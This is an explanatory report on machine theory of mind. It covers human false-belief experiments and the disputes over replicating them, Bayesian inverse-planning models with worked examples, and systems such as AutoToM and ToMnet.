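# Machine theory of mind: building, testing and judging AI systems that model other agents' beliefs and goals

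## What theory of mind is and how false-belief tests work

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence what they do. For example, someone who sees a colleague patting her pockets outside a locked office easily infers that she wants to get in and thinks she has her keys, so she will probably keep searching for a while before she calls the porter. Machine theory of mind is a computational system's ability to do the same, whatever the mechanism. Psychologists have studied the human ability for almost fifty years, mostly in small children, and AI researchers have adopted their term and their tests, along with an old debate about what passing a test proves.

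This report uses four terms from AI. An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's actions, or their probabilities, in each situation. Reward is a number that scores how well an agent is doing, and designers usually train the agent to increase it. A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people rate highly, as described in *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026).

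### From chimpanzees to false beliefs

The term "theory of mind" goes back to Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and a system of inferences about them can be used to predict behaviour. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videos of a trainer failing at a task, such as leaving a locked cage, and then photographs of possible solutions, such as an intact key and a broken one. Sarah chose the pictures that fitted the trainer's purpose, according to the encyclopedia entry *Theory of Mind*, and Premack and Woodruff credited her with a system that represents desires and intentions and links them to behaviour.

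A sceptic could easily reply that a chimpanzee who has learned that keys go with locked doors can pick the right photograph without considering what the trainer wants. Three philosophers, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman, addressed this difficulty in replies published the same year, and the remedy that emerged was to test with a false belief. As long as another person's belief is true, predictions from the belief and from the facts coincide. If Ann correctly thinks that the milk is in the fridge, anyone who knows where the milk is can predict where she will go for it without considering her mind. The two predictions differ only when she is wrong. Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, traces the first false-belief experiment with children to this exchange.

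Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research and found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others intend, see and know, but no evidence that they understand false beliefs, despite several serious attempts to find it. Later eye-tracking studies reported that apes use others' false beliefs to predict their actions, but research on human toddlers has since raised doubts about this kind of measure.

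### The classic tasks

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published the first false-belief test for children in 1983. A boy called Maxi puts chocolate into one cupboard and goes away. While he is gone, his mother moves it to a second cupboard. The child being tested, who has followed all of this, then has to indicate where Maxi will look when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child must pick the first cupboard, where Maxi still believes the chocolate is, rather than the second, where the child knows it is. Zimmer reports that no three-year-old in the study answered correctly and that children began to do so between the ages of four and six.

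The best-known version came two years later, from Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith, who used it to compare autistic children with others. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. The autistic children tended to point to the box, where the marble was, while neurotypical children and children with Down's syndrome did not. Many psychologists concluded that autistic people lack theory of mind, but that conclusion has not held up well. In every such study some autistic children passed, and in several studies autistic adults did as well as anyone else when asked the question directly. Zimmer also cites a 2019 review by Gernsbacher and Yergeau, who found that scores on theory-of-mind tasks do not predict how well people manage socially and that the tasks agree poorly with one another.

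A child can give the right answer to the Sally question for a bad reason, and the wrong answer for an innocent one, which is why the experimenter asks control questions as well:

- "Where is the marble really?" A child who never noticed the move will say "the basket" to everything, and so pass the belief question by accident. The reality question exposes this.
- "Where was the marble in the beginning?" A child who has forgotten how the story started may say "the box" without any confusion about beliefs. The memory question keeps the experimenter from counting a lapse of memory as a failure of theory of mind.
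- "Which doll is Sally?" If the child mixes up the dolls, neither answer means anything.

None of these catches a test-taker who always names the first hiding place. Detecting this requires a true-belief control, a matched story in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble, so "the basket" is the wrong answer. This control matters much more for a machine than for a four-year-old, because the machine may have read the Sally-Anne story thousands of times in training.

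In 1987 Perner and colleagues tried to make the false-belief test easier for young children. They showed children a familiar Smarties box that turned out to hold a pencil, then asked what they had thought was in it and what a friend who had not looked inside would think. This unexpected-contents task has no story to follow, and the children have just held the false belief themselves. Three-year-olds still found it hard. Perner and colleagues took this to mean that three-year-olds fail because they have trouble with the concept of belief itself, rather than with following a story.

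These results are among the best established in developmental psychology. In a 2001 meta-analysis summarised by Zimmer, Wellman and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of children aged two and a half solved false-belief tasks, that about half did at three and a half, and that success kept rising with age. *Preschoolers represent others’ false beliefs about emotions* (Smith-Flores and Feigenson, 2021) also places the milestone between ages three and five.

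The tasks above test first-order belief, a belief about the world. In a second-order task, the child has to work out what one person believes about another's belief. The Sally-Anne story becomes a second-order task if Sally watches through the window as Anne moves the marble, and Anne does not notice her. The child is asked where Sally will look (in the box, because she saw the move) and where Anne thinks Sally will look (in the basket). Someone who answers the second question with Sally's belief, instead of Anne's belief about it, says "the box" both times, so the first question works as a control on the second. Children usually manage second-order tasks between the ages of six and eight.

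### Do infants already understand false beliefs?

Four seemed to be the settled age at which children begin to understand false beliefs, until psychologists started measuring where children looked as well as what they said. In a 1994 experiment by Clements and Perner, children between three and four and a half looked towards the place where a character wrongly believed an object to be, yet more than half of them named the wrong place when asked. In *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) tested much younger children, using infants' tendency to look longer at events they did not expect.

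The 56 infants first saw an actor hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box and then, on two further trials, reach into that box again. The next step gave the actor either a true or a false belief about where the toy was. In the final trial, she reached into either the green box or a yellow one and held still while the experimenters timed how long the infant looked. The middle step had four versions, which together rule out several simpler explanations for the looking times.

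| What the actor sees | Where the toy is | Where she should think it is | What the infants were evidently not expecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The yellow box moves and goes back; the toy stays put | Green | Green | That she searches where she last paid attention |
| The toy moves from green to yellow | Yellow | Yellow | That she searches where she searched before |
| Nothing; the toy moves to yellow behind closed doors | Yellow | Green | That she searches where the toy is |
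| The toy moves to yellow; its return to green happens behind closed doors | Green | Yellow | That she searches where the toy is, or repeats her last action |

In all four versions, the infants looked reliably longer when the actor reached into the box that did not match her belief. The statistical interaction between belief and reach was strong (F(1, 48) = 31.24, p < 0.0001), although each of the eight groups had only seven infants. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that children have a rudimentary grasp of belief long before they can talk about it, and that three-year-olds fail the spoken tasks because those tasks are too demanding in other ways.

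Other laboratories then had difficulty replicating such results. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) used the same looking-time method with infants up to 18 months old and found looking times consistent with the infants having no clear expectation about a mistaken agent. Much of the remaining support came from a second method, anticipatory looking, in which researchers record where a child looks before the actor moves. Southgate, Senju and Csibra had reported in 2007 that two-year-olds look ahead to the place where a mistaken actor will search. Kulke and colleagues (2018) repeated four influential anticipatory-looking tasks with the original materials. Only one replicated, and it no longer did once they removed confounds. Scores on the different tasks also did not correlate, although they should if the tasks all measure one ability.

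The most informative replication attempt is probably *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (Kampis, Kármán et al., 2021), because two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the 160 toddlers looked to the place where the agent was about to act, even when the agent had no false belief. If the task doesn't get toddlers to predict the agent's action, researchers can't use it to find out what toddlers base their predictions on. The result removes an important piece of evidence that infants have theory of mind, though Kampis and colleagues caution that it leaves open whether they do.

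Some of the evidence is positive. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tested 66 two-year-olds with four measures. Anticipatory looking and an interactive task gave no evidence that the children understood false beliefs, but looking time and pupil size showed some sensitivity to outcomes that clashed with the agent's belief. Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues (2018) called the question open and asked both sides of the debate to run a large study together.

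Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, including Baillargeon, have now published the first stage of that study as *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025). They showed 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months an animated chase in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character had hidden. Adults expected the chaser to go to the hiding place when it knew, and showed no such preference when it did not. Toddlers looked towards the hiding place in both cases, and if anything more strongly when the chaser was ignorant. Zimmer, who worked on the project, suspects a fault in the animations, such as a difference in timing between the two conditions, and points to other experiments in which children of this age do tell knowledge from ignorance. The study did not test false belief. It therefore remains unproven that infants understand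 false beliefs, although it is well established that children pass spoken false-belief tasks at around age four.

### Passing without attributing a belief

Perner and Ruffman argued in 2005 that the infant results, even if perfectly reliable, would not show an understanding of belief, because an infant could rely on a rule about behaviour, namely that people look for things where they last saw them. That rule gives the right box in every row of the table above. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that it also gives the right answer for Maxi and for Sally.

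Children might instead use an even simpler rule, expecting anyone who saw the move to choose the right box and anyone who missed it to choose the wrong one. With only two boxes, the wrong one is the empty one, which is also where a person with a false belief would look. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* tests this possibility with 81 children of about three and a half, adding a condition in which the agent was ignorant rather than mistaken. The children's looks and actions distinguished true from false belief, but mostly did not distinguish false belief from ignorance.

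Onishi and Baillargeon had anticipated the objection. They noted that the rule demands more than it seems to, since the infant must still separate her own view from the actor's, keep track of what the actor saw, and grasp that the actor's view determines where the actor will search. They also reported that infants can predict an actor's search even when the actor never saw the toy disappear and had to infer its location from cues. They thought a single system for beliefs was a simpler explanation than a long list of separate rules. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) extended the argument by testing 18-month-olds on false beliefs about what an object is, whereas earlier work had mostly tested beliefs about where it is. They were responding to Perner and Ruffman's own demand that a claim of belief understanding rest on success in a variety of situations.

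That demand seems right, and four-year-olds meet it. Nobody in the Smarties task is looking for anything, so a rule about where people search can't explain the children's success, and anyone defending behaviour rules has to add one about boxes and their usual contents. Each further kind of task requires another rule. The evidence on infants is less clear. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, swapped the actor during the looking-time task and found that 16-month-olds attributed the first actor's belief to the newcomer. An adult would not do that. But the behaviour rule also has trouble explaining the result if the newcomer had not seen the toy anywhere.

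The argument from simplicity is weaker when the test-taker is a machine. A toddler has probably not memorised hundreds of links between situations and actions, but a large language model can store a great many, and its training text contains many descriptions of people looking for things where they left them.

### Four claims about a machine

The claim that a machine has theory of mind can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

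The most modest claim is that the machine predicts behaviour. Given the story, it answers "the basket". Large language models have done this on written false-belief stories for some years, and they may need only a rule that maps cues directly to behaviour. Moore and colleagues call this associative theory of mind.

Saying that a machine represents beliefs is a larger claim than saying it answers false-belief questions correctly. It means that something inside the machine represents where Sally thinks the marble is, separately from where the marble is, and that the machine's predictions depend on this representation. Correct answers support the claim only to the extent that the machine still answers correctly when Sally forms her belief in an unfamiliar way (she hears a rumour, or the box turns out to be made of glass) and when the true-belief control reverses the correct answer. Researchers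 can also look for the representation directly in the network's internal activity.

A machine might represent beliefs correctly and still not act on them. For example, it might predict that Sally will go to the basket but, when told to help her, do nothing to save her the wasted trip. Literal theory of mind is correctly reporting or predicting another agent's mental states or behaviour, while functional theory of mind is choosing one's own actions well in light of those states. The children in the 1994 experiment looked at the right place but gave the wrong answer, which shows that people's responses to the same belief can differ too. The most demanding form is planning theory of mind, which means finding out what someone believes and wants, then choosing actions that change this in an intended way. Moore and colleagues argue that tests such as Sally-Anne cannot measure it because the test-taker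 only observes Sally and never has to deal with her.

The last claim is that the machine does all this as people do, by a similar process and with similar mistakes. Human-level scores do not establish this, and they would not establish it for infants either if Burnside and her colleagues are right that infants reach the expected answer by a different mechanism from adults. Keller and Eisenmann think it likely that a system that has learned about the world only through language will show theory of mind in a different form and will make mistakes no child would, for instance about what a person can see through a transparent bag. Such mistakes are strong evidence against human likeness. How much they also count against the other three claims depends on whether the machine misjudged the person's belief or only the properties of the bag.

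## Inferring a person's goals and beliefs from their actions

A programmer can make sure that a machine represents beliefs by writing them in by hand, with one variable for where the milk is, another for where Ann thinks it is, and a rule for how people act on what they think. Inverse planning uses this kind of model to infer the goals and beliefs that would make an observed action sensible, usually by Bayes' rule. It is called inverse because ordinary planning starts from a goal and works out what to do. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) used inverse planning in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* to infer an agent's goal in a simple animated world and to predict how it would act when the obstacles changed.

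### The procedure

Inverse planning has three steps:

1. List the hypotheses. Each one pairs a goal g that the person might have with a belief b about the situation, and has a prior probability P(g, b), meaning its probability before the person does anything.
2. For each pair, work out how likely a roughly rational person with that goal and that belief would be to take each available action.
3. Observe what the person actually does, and shift probability towards the pairs that made this action likely.

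The second step needs a value V(a; g, b) for each action a, usually the benefit the person can expect from it minus the effort it costs. A perfectly rational person would always take the action with the highest value. Real people sometimes don't, so most models use the softmax rule, which makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | g, b) = exp(β · V(a; g, b)) / Σ exp(β · V(a′; g, b))

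The sum runs over every available action a′, so that the probabilities add up to one. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always chooses the best action. In between, she makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. For example, she may well take a slightly longer route, but she is unlikely to set off in the opposite direction.

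The third step is Bayes' rule:

P(g, b | a) = P(a | g, b) · P(g, b) / P(a)

Here P(a) is the sum of P(a | g, b) · P(g, b) over all the pairs. To get the probability of a goal on its own, the program adds up the probabilities of the pairs that contain it. When the person acts again, the program uses the result of the first calculation as the new P(g, b), after updating it for anything she has seen in the meantime.

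### Why goals and beliefs have to be inferred together

Suppose an office kitchen keeps tea on the left shelf and coffee on the right, and somebody swaps them. A colleague then comes in, and there is a 20% chance that she saw the swap. She is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and people have a 90% chance of walking to the shelf where they believe their drink is. In the softmax rule, this corresponds to a β of about 2.2 if that shelf is worth 1 to her and the other 0. She walks to the left shelf.

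An observer who assumes that she knows the truth will reason that the coffee is now on the left, and infer that she wants coffee with probability 0.90. An observer who models her belief has four cases to consider:

| She wants | Saw the swap? | Prior | Chance of walking left | Prior × chance | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | No | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Tea | Yes | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
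| Coffee | No | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Coffee | Yes | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.50, gives the last column. The two tea rows add up to 0.74, so this observer infers that she probably wants tea. Both observers saw the same walk and applied the same rule of choice, but they reached opposite conclusions because only one allowed for a false belief.

An observer needs to infer her belief and her goal together. In the table, the probability that she saw the swap is still exactly 0.20 after she walks left, so an observer who considered only her belief would learn nothing from the walk. But the walk links her belief to her goal. If the observer then learns that she never drinks tea, the probability that she saw the swap rises from 0.20 to 0.69, and if she never drinks coffee, it falls below 0.03. An observer who had kept only separate probabilities for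 which drink she wants and whether she saw the swap could not draw either conclusion.

Suppose she reaches the left shelf, sees coffee, and turns towards the right shelf. She now knows where both drinks are, and again makes the correct choice with probability 0.9. The observer who models belief becomes almost sure that she wants tea (0.96) and that she had missed the swap (0.95). The other observer returns to a probability of 0.50 that she wants tea, because her first move pointed to coffee and her second to tea, and must treat one of the moves as a mistake.

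### The maze experiments

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched cartoon aliens move through small mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. Every maze had a wall, and in some mazes the wall had a gap. In the models, the alien always knew the whole maze, so the experiments tested only inferences about goals.

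Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with three versions of inverse planning. In the first, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second, it can change goals along the way. In the third, it can visit a subgoal first, as someone might stop at a shop on the way home. They also tested a simple heuristic, which assumes that the alien wants whatever it has just moved towards. In a second experiment, participants saw a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach the same place by up to four routes, then predicted its route from a new start. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

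| Model | Goal while the alien moves | Earlier goal, in hindsight | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The rule of thumb does surprisingly well in the first two columns. On most paths it makes the same predictions as inverse planning, since an alien that heads straight for A has also just moved towards A. The two differ in a few trials where the alien walks round the wall even though the gap would have been a short cut to B. For a while, its latest steps fit A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. The rule of thumb gave A and B about the same rating. A builder who tested only on straightforward paths would have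 found little reason to prefer inverse planning.

In the third experiment, some aliens made the same detour every time, and people expected them to make it again. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The model with changing goals treated each detour as a change of goal and so predicted more changes at random places. Only the subgoal model made the same prediction as people, although it had been poor at inferring earlier goals in hindsight.

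### The food-truck study

None of these models could represent a false belief. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011), a conference paper by the same three researchers, presented a model that could. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) followed with a fuller test.

A hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a method limited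 to visible objects as possible goals can't produce this answer.

For a single action, the model of Baker and colleagues multiplies four probabilities:

P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desires) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desires, situation)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The student starts with some belief about the trucks and some desire for each. He updates his belief by Bayes' rule using whatever is in his line of sight, then chooses his next step by the softmax rule, with a small penalty for every step. Computer scientists call this kind of model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The observer runs it for many combinations of initial belief and desire and weights each combination by how well it explains the path.

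Sixteen participants rated the student's desires and initial belief in 73 such scenarios. In a second experiment, 176 people recruited online saw only a searcher's path and knew which of three food carts he preferred. They had to infer where each cart stood and were not asked about his beliefs.

The study also compared the full model with three other models. One assumed that the student knew where all the trucks were. Another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third left out mental states and calculated the ratings directly from his movements towards or away from each spot, using weights that the researchers had fitted to participants' answers.

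| Model | Desires | Initial beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student knows everything | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking is free | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

A model in which the student knows everything cannot predict ratings of his false beliefs. It is also worse at predicting his desires, for the same reason that the first observer in the kitchen got the drink wrong. The model in which walking takes no effort fails because passing a truck is informative only if the extra steps take effort.

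The movement cues are a more serious alternative, since they predicted beliefs about as well as the full model. However, their predictions mostly fell into two clusters with little variation within each, and they did worst of all on desires. They also needed a new set of 48 weights for the second experiment, while the full model needed only a new value of β.

Two features of these studies limit what a builder can conclude from the high correlations. Baker and colleagues left five of the original 78 scenarios out of the analysis because they did not fit the assumption of a rational agent, so the correlations cover only behaviour that fits that assumption. More importantly, the correlations measure only agreement with human observers. The student is a triangle on a screen, so it has no actual beliefs or preferences against which to check the observers' judgements. Baker and colleagues suggest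 that people may overestimate how rational others are, in which case a model could match the observers perfectly and still be wrong about the people they observe.

The approach also extends to actions that nobody sees. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* deals with inferences such as guessing from an open door that somebody left in a hurry. Its model first reconstructs what the person probably did, then infers their mental state. The model fitted participants' judgements better than a simple cue-based alternative.

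### What a builder has to choose

Anyone building such a system has to decide which goals and beliefs to list, because Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses on the list. If the colleague in the kitchen went left for the sugar, but both observers consider only tea and coffee, neither can infer the real goal, and their probabilities for tea and coffee will still add up to one. The form of the hypotheses also matters. The food-truck model gives each truck a separate value, which works for choosing lunch. But separate values for coffee and milk can't represent the preferences of someone who likes them together and gets nothing from either alone.

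A bad list of hypotheses can be hard to spot. Both observers in the kitchen expected her to walk left with probability 0.5, so nothing seemed wrong with either model when she did. Only her turning back suggested that one of them was wrong, because the observer who modelled her belief had given the whole sequence, left and then back to the right, a probability of 0.35, and the other had given it 0.09. A builder can compare models this way on recorded behaviour without knowing what anybody was thinking. Baker and colleagues did so with the aliens' paths, and in all three experiments the model that made the paths most probable also best matched people's judgements. People may also adjust their list of hypotheses to the behaviour they see.

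Another sign of this problem is an implausibly low β. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as a mistake, so it fitted people best with a β of 0.5, while the model with changing goals could use 2.0. Adding hypotheses isn't enough to fix this, because a long enough list of subgoals will explain any path. The prior also has to make complicated explanations less probable, so that the program infers a subgoal only when the detour is large or repeated.

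The next choice is how rational to assume the person is. If β is too low, the program learns little from people's actions. At β = 0, the walk to the left leaves the probability of tea at 0.50. If β is too high, the program treats every slip as deliberate. With an infinite β, the observer that models belief gives tea a reasonable probability of 0.80 after the first walk. But the observer that assumes full knowledge can't explain why she turns back, because a perfectly rational and fully informed person would never do that. Every hypothesis then has a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

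A deeper problem is that β describes only random mistakes, and people also make systematic ones. In general, behaviour alone cannot show how much of a choice was preference and how much was error, as the section on helping explains. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) note in *ToM4AI 2026*, a collection of workshop papers, that cognitive scientists treat human bias as evidence about how the mind works, while engineers treat it as a flaw to correct. For inverse planning, the cognitive scientists' view seems more useful, at least about the people the machine observes, because a machine that assumes these people are unbiased will mistake some of their biases for preferences.

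The last choice is how much computation to use. The program has to solve a planning problem for every hypothesis, and the number of hypotheses grows quickly. Three carts in three places, two of which may be closed, make 24 possible worlds, and the searcher can start with various beliefs about them. Exact planning under such uncertainty is intractable in general, so Baker and colleagues used approximate methods even for their tiny campus. They also suggest a procedure that needs less computation, which alternates between updating beliefs given desires and desires given beliefs. A builder can reduce the computation further by dropping unlikely hypotheses early, but a later action may favour one that has been dropped. From the outside, this failure looks the same as leaving the hypothesis off the original list.

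### Letting a language model write the hypotheses

A person can write the list of hypotheses by hand for food trucks, but not for arbitrary stories about people. Several groups have therefore combined inverse planning with a language model, which can suggest hypotheses about almost any situation. In the earlier hybrids, a person still had to specify which mental variables mattered for each kind of question. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automated this step too.

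AutoToM takes a story and a question about somebody's mind. A language model first extracts the events in order and proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question, looking only at the latest moment in the story. For each hidden variable it writes a few possible values, and the program discards the unlikely ones. The language model then estimates the separate probabilities in the formula, such as how likely a person with a given belief and goal would be to act as she did, and the program combines them by Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another variable or an earlier moment and tries again. It scores each attempt as follows:

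U = −H − α · n

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty, n is the number of hidden mental variables, and α is a small penalty for each variable.

In one of the paper's examples, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey then nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging a bouquet with them. AutoToM is asked whether she believes the roses are fresh. Its first model included the state of the roses, her observation and her belief, but not her action. This model gave each answer a probability of 0.50 and scored −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693, so AutoToM added her action and her goal. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet and is using these roses presumably thinks they are fresh.

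In the first version of the paper, AutoToM used GPT-4o as its language model and averaged 80.9% across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, while GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%. The improvement was large on MMToM-QA, which has unusually long contexts (75.5% against 44.0%), and on Hi-ToM, which asks about beliefs about beliefs (72.5% against 50.0%), but small on the everyday stories of BigToM (86.9% against 82.4%). Hand-specified models did only slightly better overall, at 82.7%. However, a specialised method called SymbolicToM scored 98.6% on ToMi, the one set it was built for, where AutoToM scored 88.3%. AutoToM is selective about which moments in a story it considers, and a variant that always considered every moment used more computation and was less accurate.

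These results support the division of labour, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the results don't show how much the Bayesian part would add to a stronger model. The language model also supplies every probability in the calculation, and Bayes' rule can't correct a bad estimate. Zhang and colleagues report that the model sometimes proposed irrelevant hypotheses, misjudged the probabilities when several hypotheses were similar, or failed to identify a relevant variable.

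The scoring rule can make this last mistake worse, because it rewards confidence rather than accuracy. In the kitchen, the observer who ignored belief was 90% sure of the wrong drink, while the better observer was only 74% sure of the right one. The first answer has the lower entropy, 0.33 against 0.57, and the first model is also penalised less because it has fewer variables. The rule would therefore select the model that gets the drink wrong. AutoToM avoids this only if the language model includes belief in its first proposal, as it did for Kavya. A safer rule would also take into account how probable each model made the behaviour, although in the kitchen this would not have helped until she turned round.

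Thought tracing, another hybrid from 2025, has a language model write several hypotheses about a character's thoughts in plain words and reweights them as the story goes on. It too relies on the language model both to write the hypotheses and to rate how well they fit the story.

A hybrid's hypotheses are explicit, so a person can see which one is wrong and correct it. In the collection edited by Alon and colleagues, Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, a program that uses such corrections. SAMI suggests contacts to students on an online degree course. It uses a language model to pick out facts from their introductions. If a student writes that she works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI may record Seoul as her home. When she objects, a second layer of the program traces the mistake to the step that read her introduction, changes the record and explains the change to her. Beliefs and goals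 are harder to correct because the person may not know that the machine has attributed them to her.

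## Training agents to predict their partners and coordinate with them

Inverse planning needs a list, written by a programmer or a language model, of what people might want and believe. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) tried to predict agents without such a list. They built a neural network, ToMnet, that learns to predict what agents will do by observing many of them. Its design does not assume that agents have goals, hold beliefs or choose sensibly.

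### How ToMnet works

ToMnet observes artificial agents in gridworlds, which here are 11-by-11 mazes with a few random walls and four coloured objects. An agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is, and the episode ends when it steps on an object or runs out of time. In each round of training, ToMnet receives recordings of one agent's past episodes, and sometimes the start of a new one, and has to predict what the agent will do next. It is then tested on agents that were not used in training, so it has to learn how to predict a new agent's behaviour from a few examples, which is known as meta-learning.

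The network has three parts:

- The character network takes in the agent's past episodes. It turns each one into a short list of numbers and adds the lists up. The total, the character embedding, describes how this agent differs from others, for example in which object it prefers.
- The mental-state network takes in the current episode so far, together with the character embedding. Its output is a grid of numbers that can reflect what the agent has seen and done in this episode.
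- The prediction network takes in both outputs and the current state of the maze. It puts out a probability for each possible next action, a probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained all three parts together, using only prediction accuracy as the objective. The training did not require the mental-state network's output to resemble a belief.

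In the simplest experiment, the agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for the five actions. ToMnet's predictions came close to those of an exact application of Bayes' rule. The next agents planned their routes to a favourite object. In one population, a fifth of the agents received a penalty of 0.5 per step instead of 0.01, so they usually took the nearest object. After a single episode in which an agent went a long way for the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for orange from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would probably do so again. The food-truck model draws the same kind of conclusion from the effort of walking, but its researchers wrote the penalty for effort into the model by hand.

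The hardest agents to predict were neural networks trained by reward to reach a star and then a favourite object. Some had memory but no sight, some could see the squares around them but had no memory, and some had both. ToMnet was trained on 120 of these agents and tested on 120 others. The table shows its prediction error on the new agents, with and without two of its parts.

| Parts in use | Next action | Object taken | Squares visited |
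|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction network only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| With character network | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With mental-state network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

Judging by its error, the full network typically gave a probability of about 48% to the agent's actual next action, compared with 33% for the prediction network alone. Information about the agent's character improved predictions more than information about the current episode, especially predictions of which object the agent would take.

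### Predicting a mistaken agent

This version of ToMnet had no output for where an agent thinks an object is, so Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether it predicted what a mistaken agent would do, as researchers do with infants and apes. The agents had a memory and could see two squares in every direction. As before, each agent had to reach the star before collecting its favourite object. One time in ten, the four objects swapped places as the agent stepped on the star. An agent that could see the swap could react to it, but if the swap happened out of view, the agent's next move was the same as if nothing had happened. ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including every swap.

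In a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, the researchers steered an agent away from its favourite blue object to the star, then either swapped the objects or left them alone. They could put the blue object's original place out of the agent's sight by making the path longer. In the true-belief control, agents saw the swap and became much less likely to turn back towards that place. Agents that missed the swap turned back as usual. ToMnet predicted both behaviours.

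Rabinowitz and colleagues had designed this scenario by hand, so they also checked ToMnet's predictions for swaps in random mazes. ToMnet correctly predicted that nearby swaps would affect an agent's next move more than distant ones, but it wrongly predicted some reaction to swaps that the agent could not see. It also predicted that agents would correct their course later. When the population included agents with wider and narrower views, ToMnet inferred how far each agent could see from its past behaviour.

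A later version of ToMnet could also report agents' beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to state where they believed each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these statements from the agents' movements. ToMnet learned that agents with a narrow view are more likely to report an outdated location. But this training requires access to the agents' reports, and the researchers expect such information to be much scarcer outside a gridworld.

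### Did it learn about beliefs?

Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where the objects never moved. Surprisingly, its predictions about swaps followed the same pattern. It had never seen a swap, so it could not simply have memorised how agents respond to them. Presumably it had learned from agents that did not yet know where objects were. Agents in the training mazes often did not head for a favourite object until they had seen it, so what an agent had been able to see predicted its next move better than the full map did.

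ToMnet's predictions differed between agents with wide and narrow views, and it predicted that agents would change course later, after a swap they had missed. A fixed rule of ignoring whatever is far from the agent can't explain either result, although ToMnet could have produced much of the same pattern by learning such a rule, without any reference to what the agent knows.

Perner and Ruffman's behaviour rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, is harder to exclude. A network that had learned this rule, along with how far each agent can see, would pass every version of the test. As Onishi and Baillargeon pointed out about infants, even this rule requires tracking what someone else has seen. But these agents learned where things were almost entirely by seeing them, so the test can't distinguish using the rule from understanding belief. A stronger test would give the agents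 another source of information, such as a sound that announces a swap. Researchers could also edit the output of the mental-state network to see whether the predicted action and the predicted belief change together.

ToMnet therefore supports the claim that a machine can learn to predict mistaken agents in situations missing from its training data, but it does not establish that the machine represents their beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this ability to watching competent agents with limited sight, rather than to anything special about the network. In the experiments with random agents, however, a ToMnet trained on one population made worse predictions about another.

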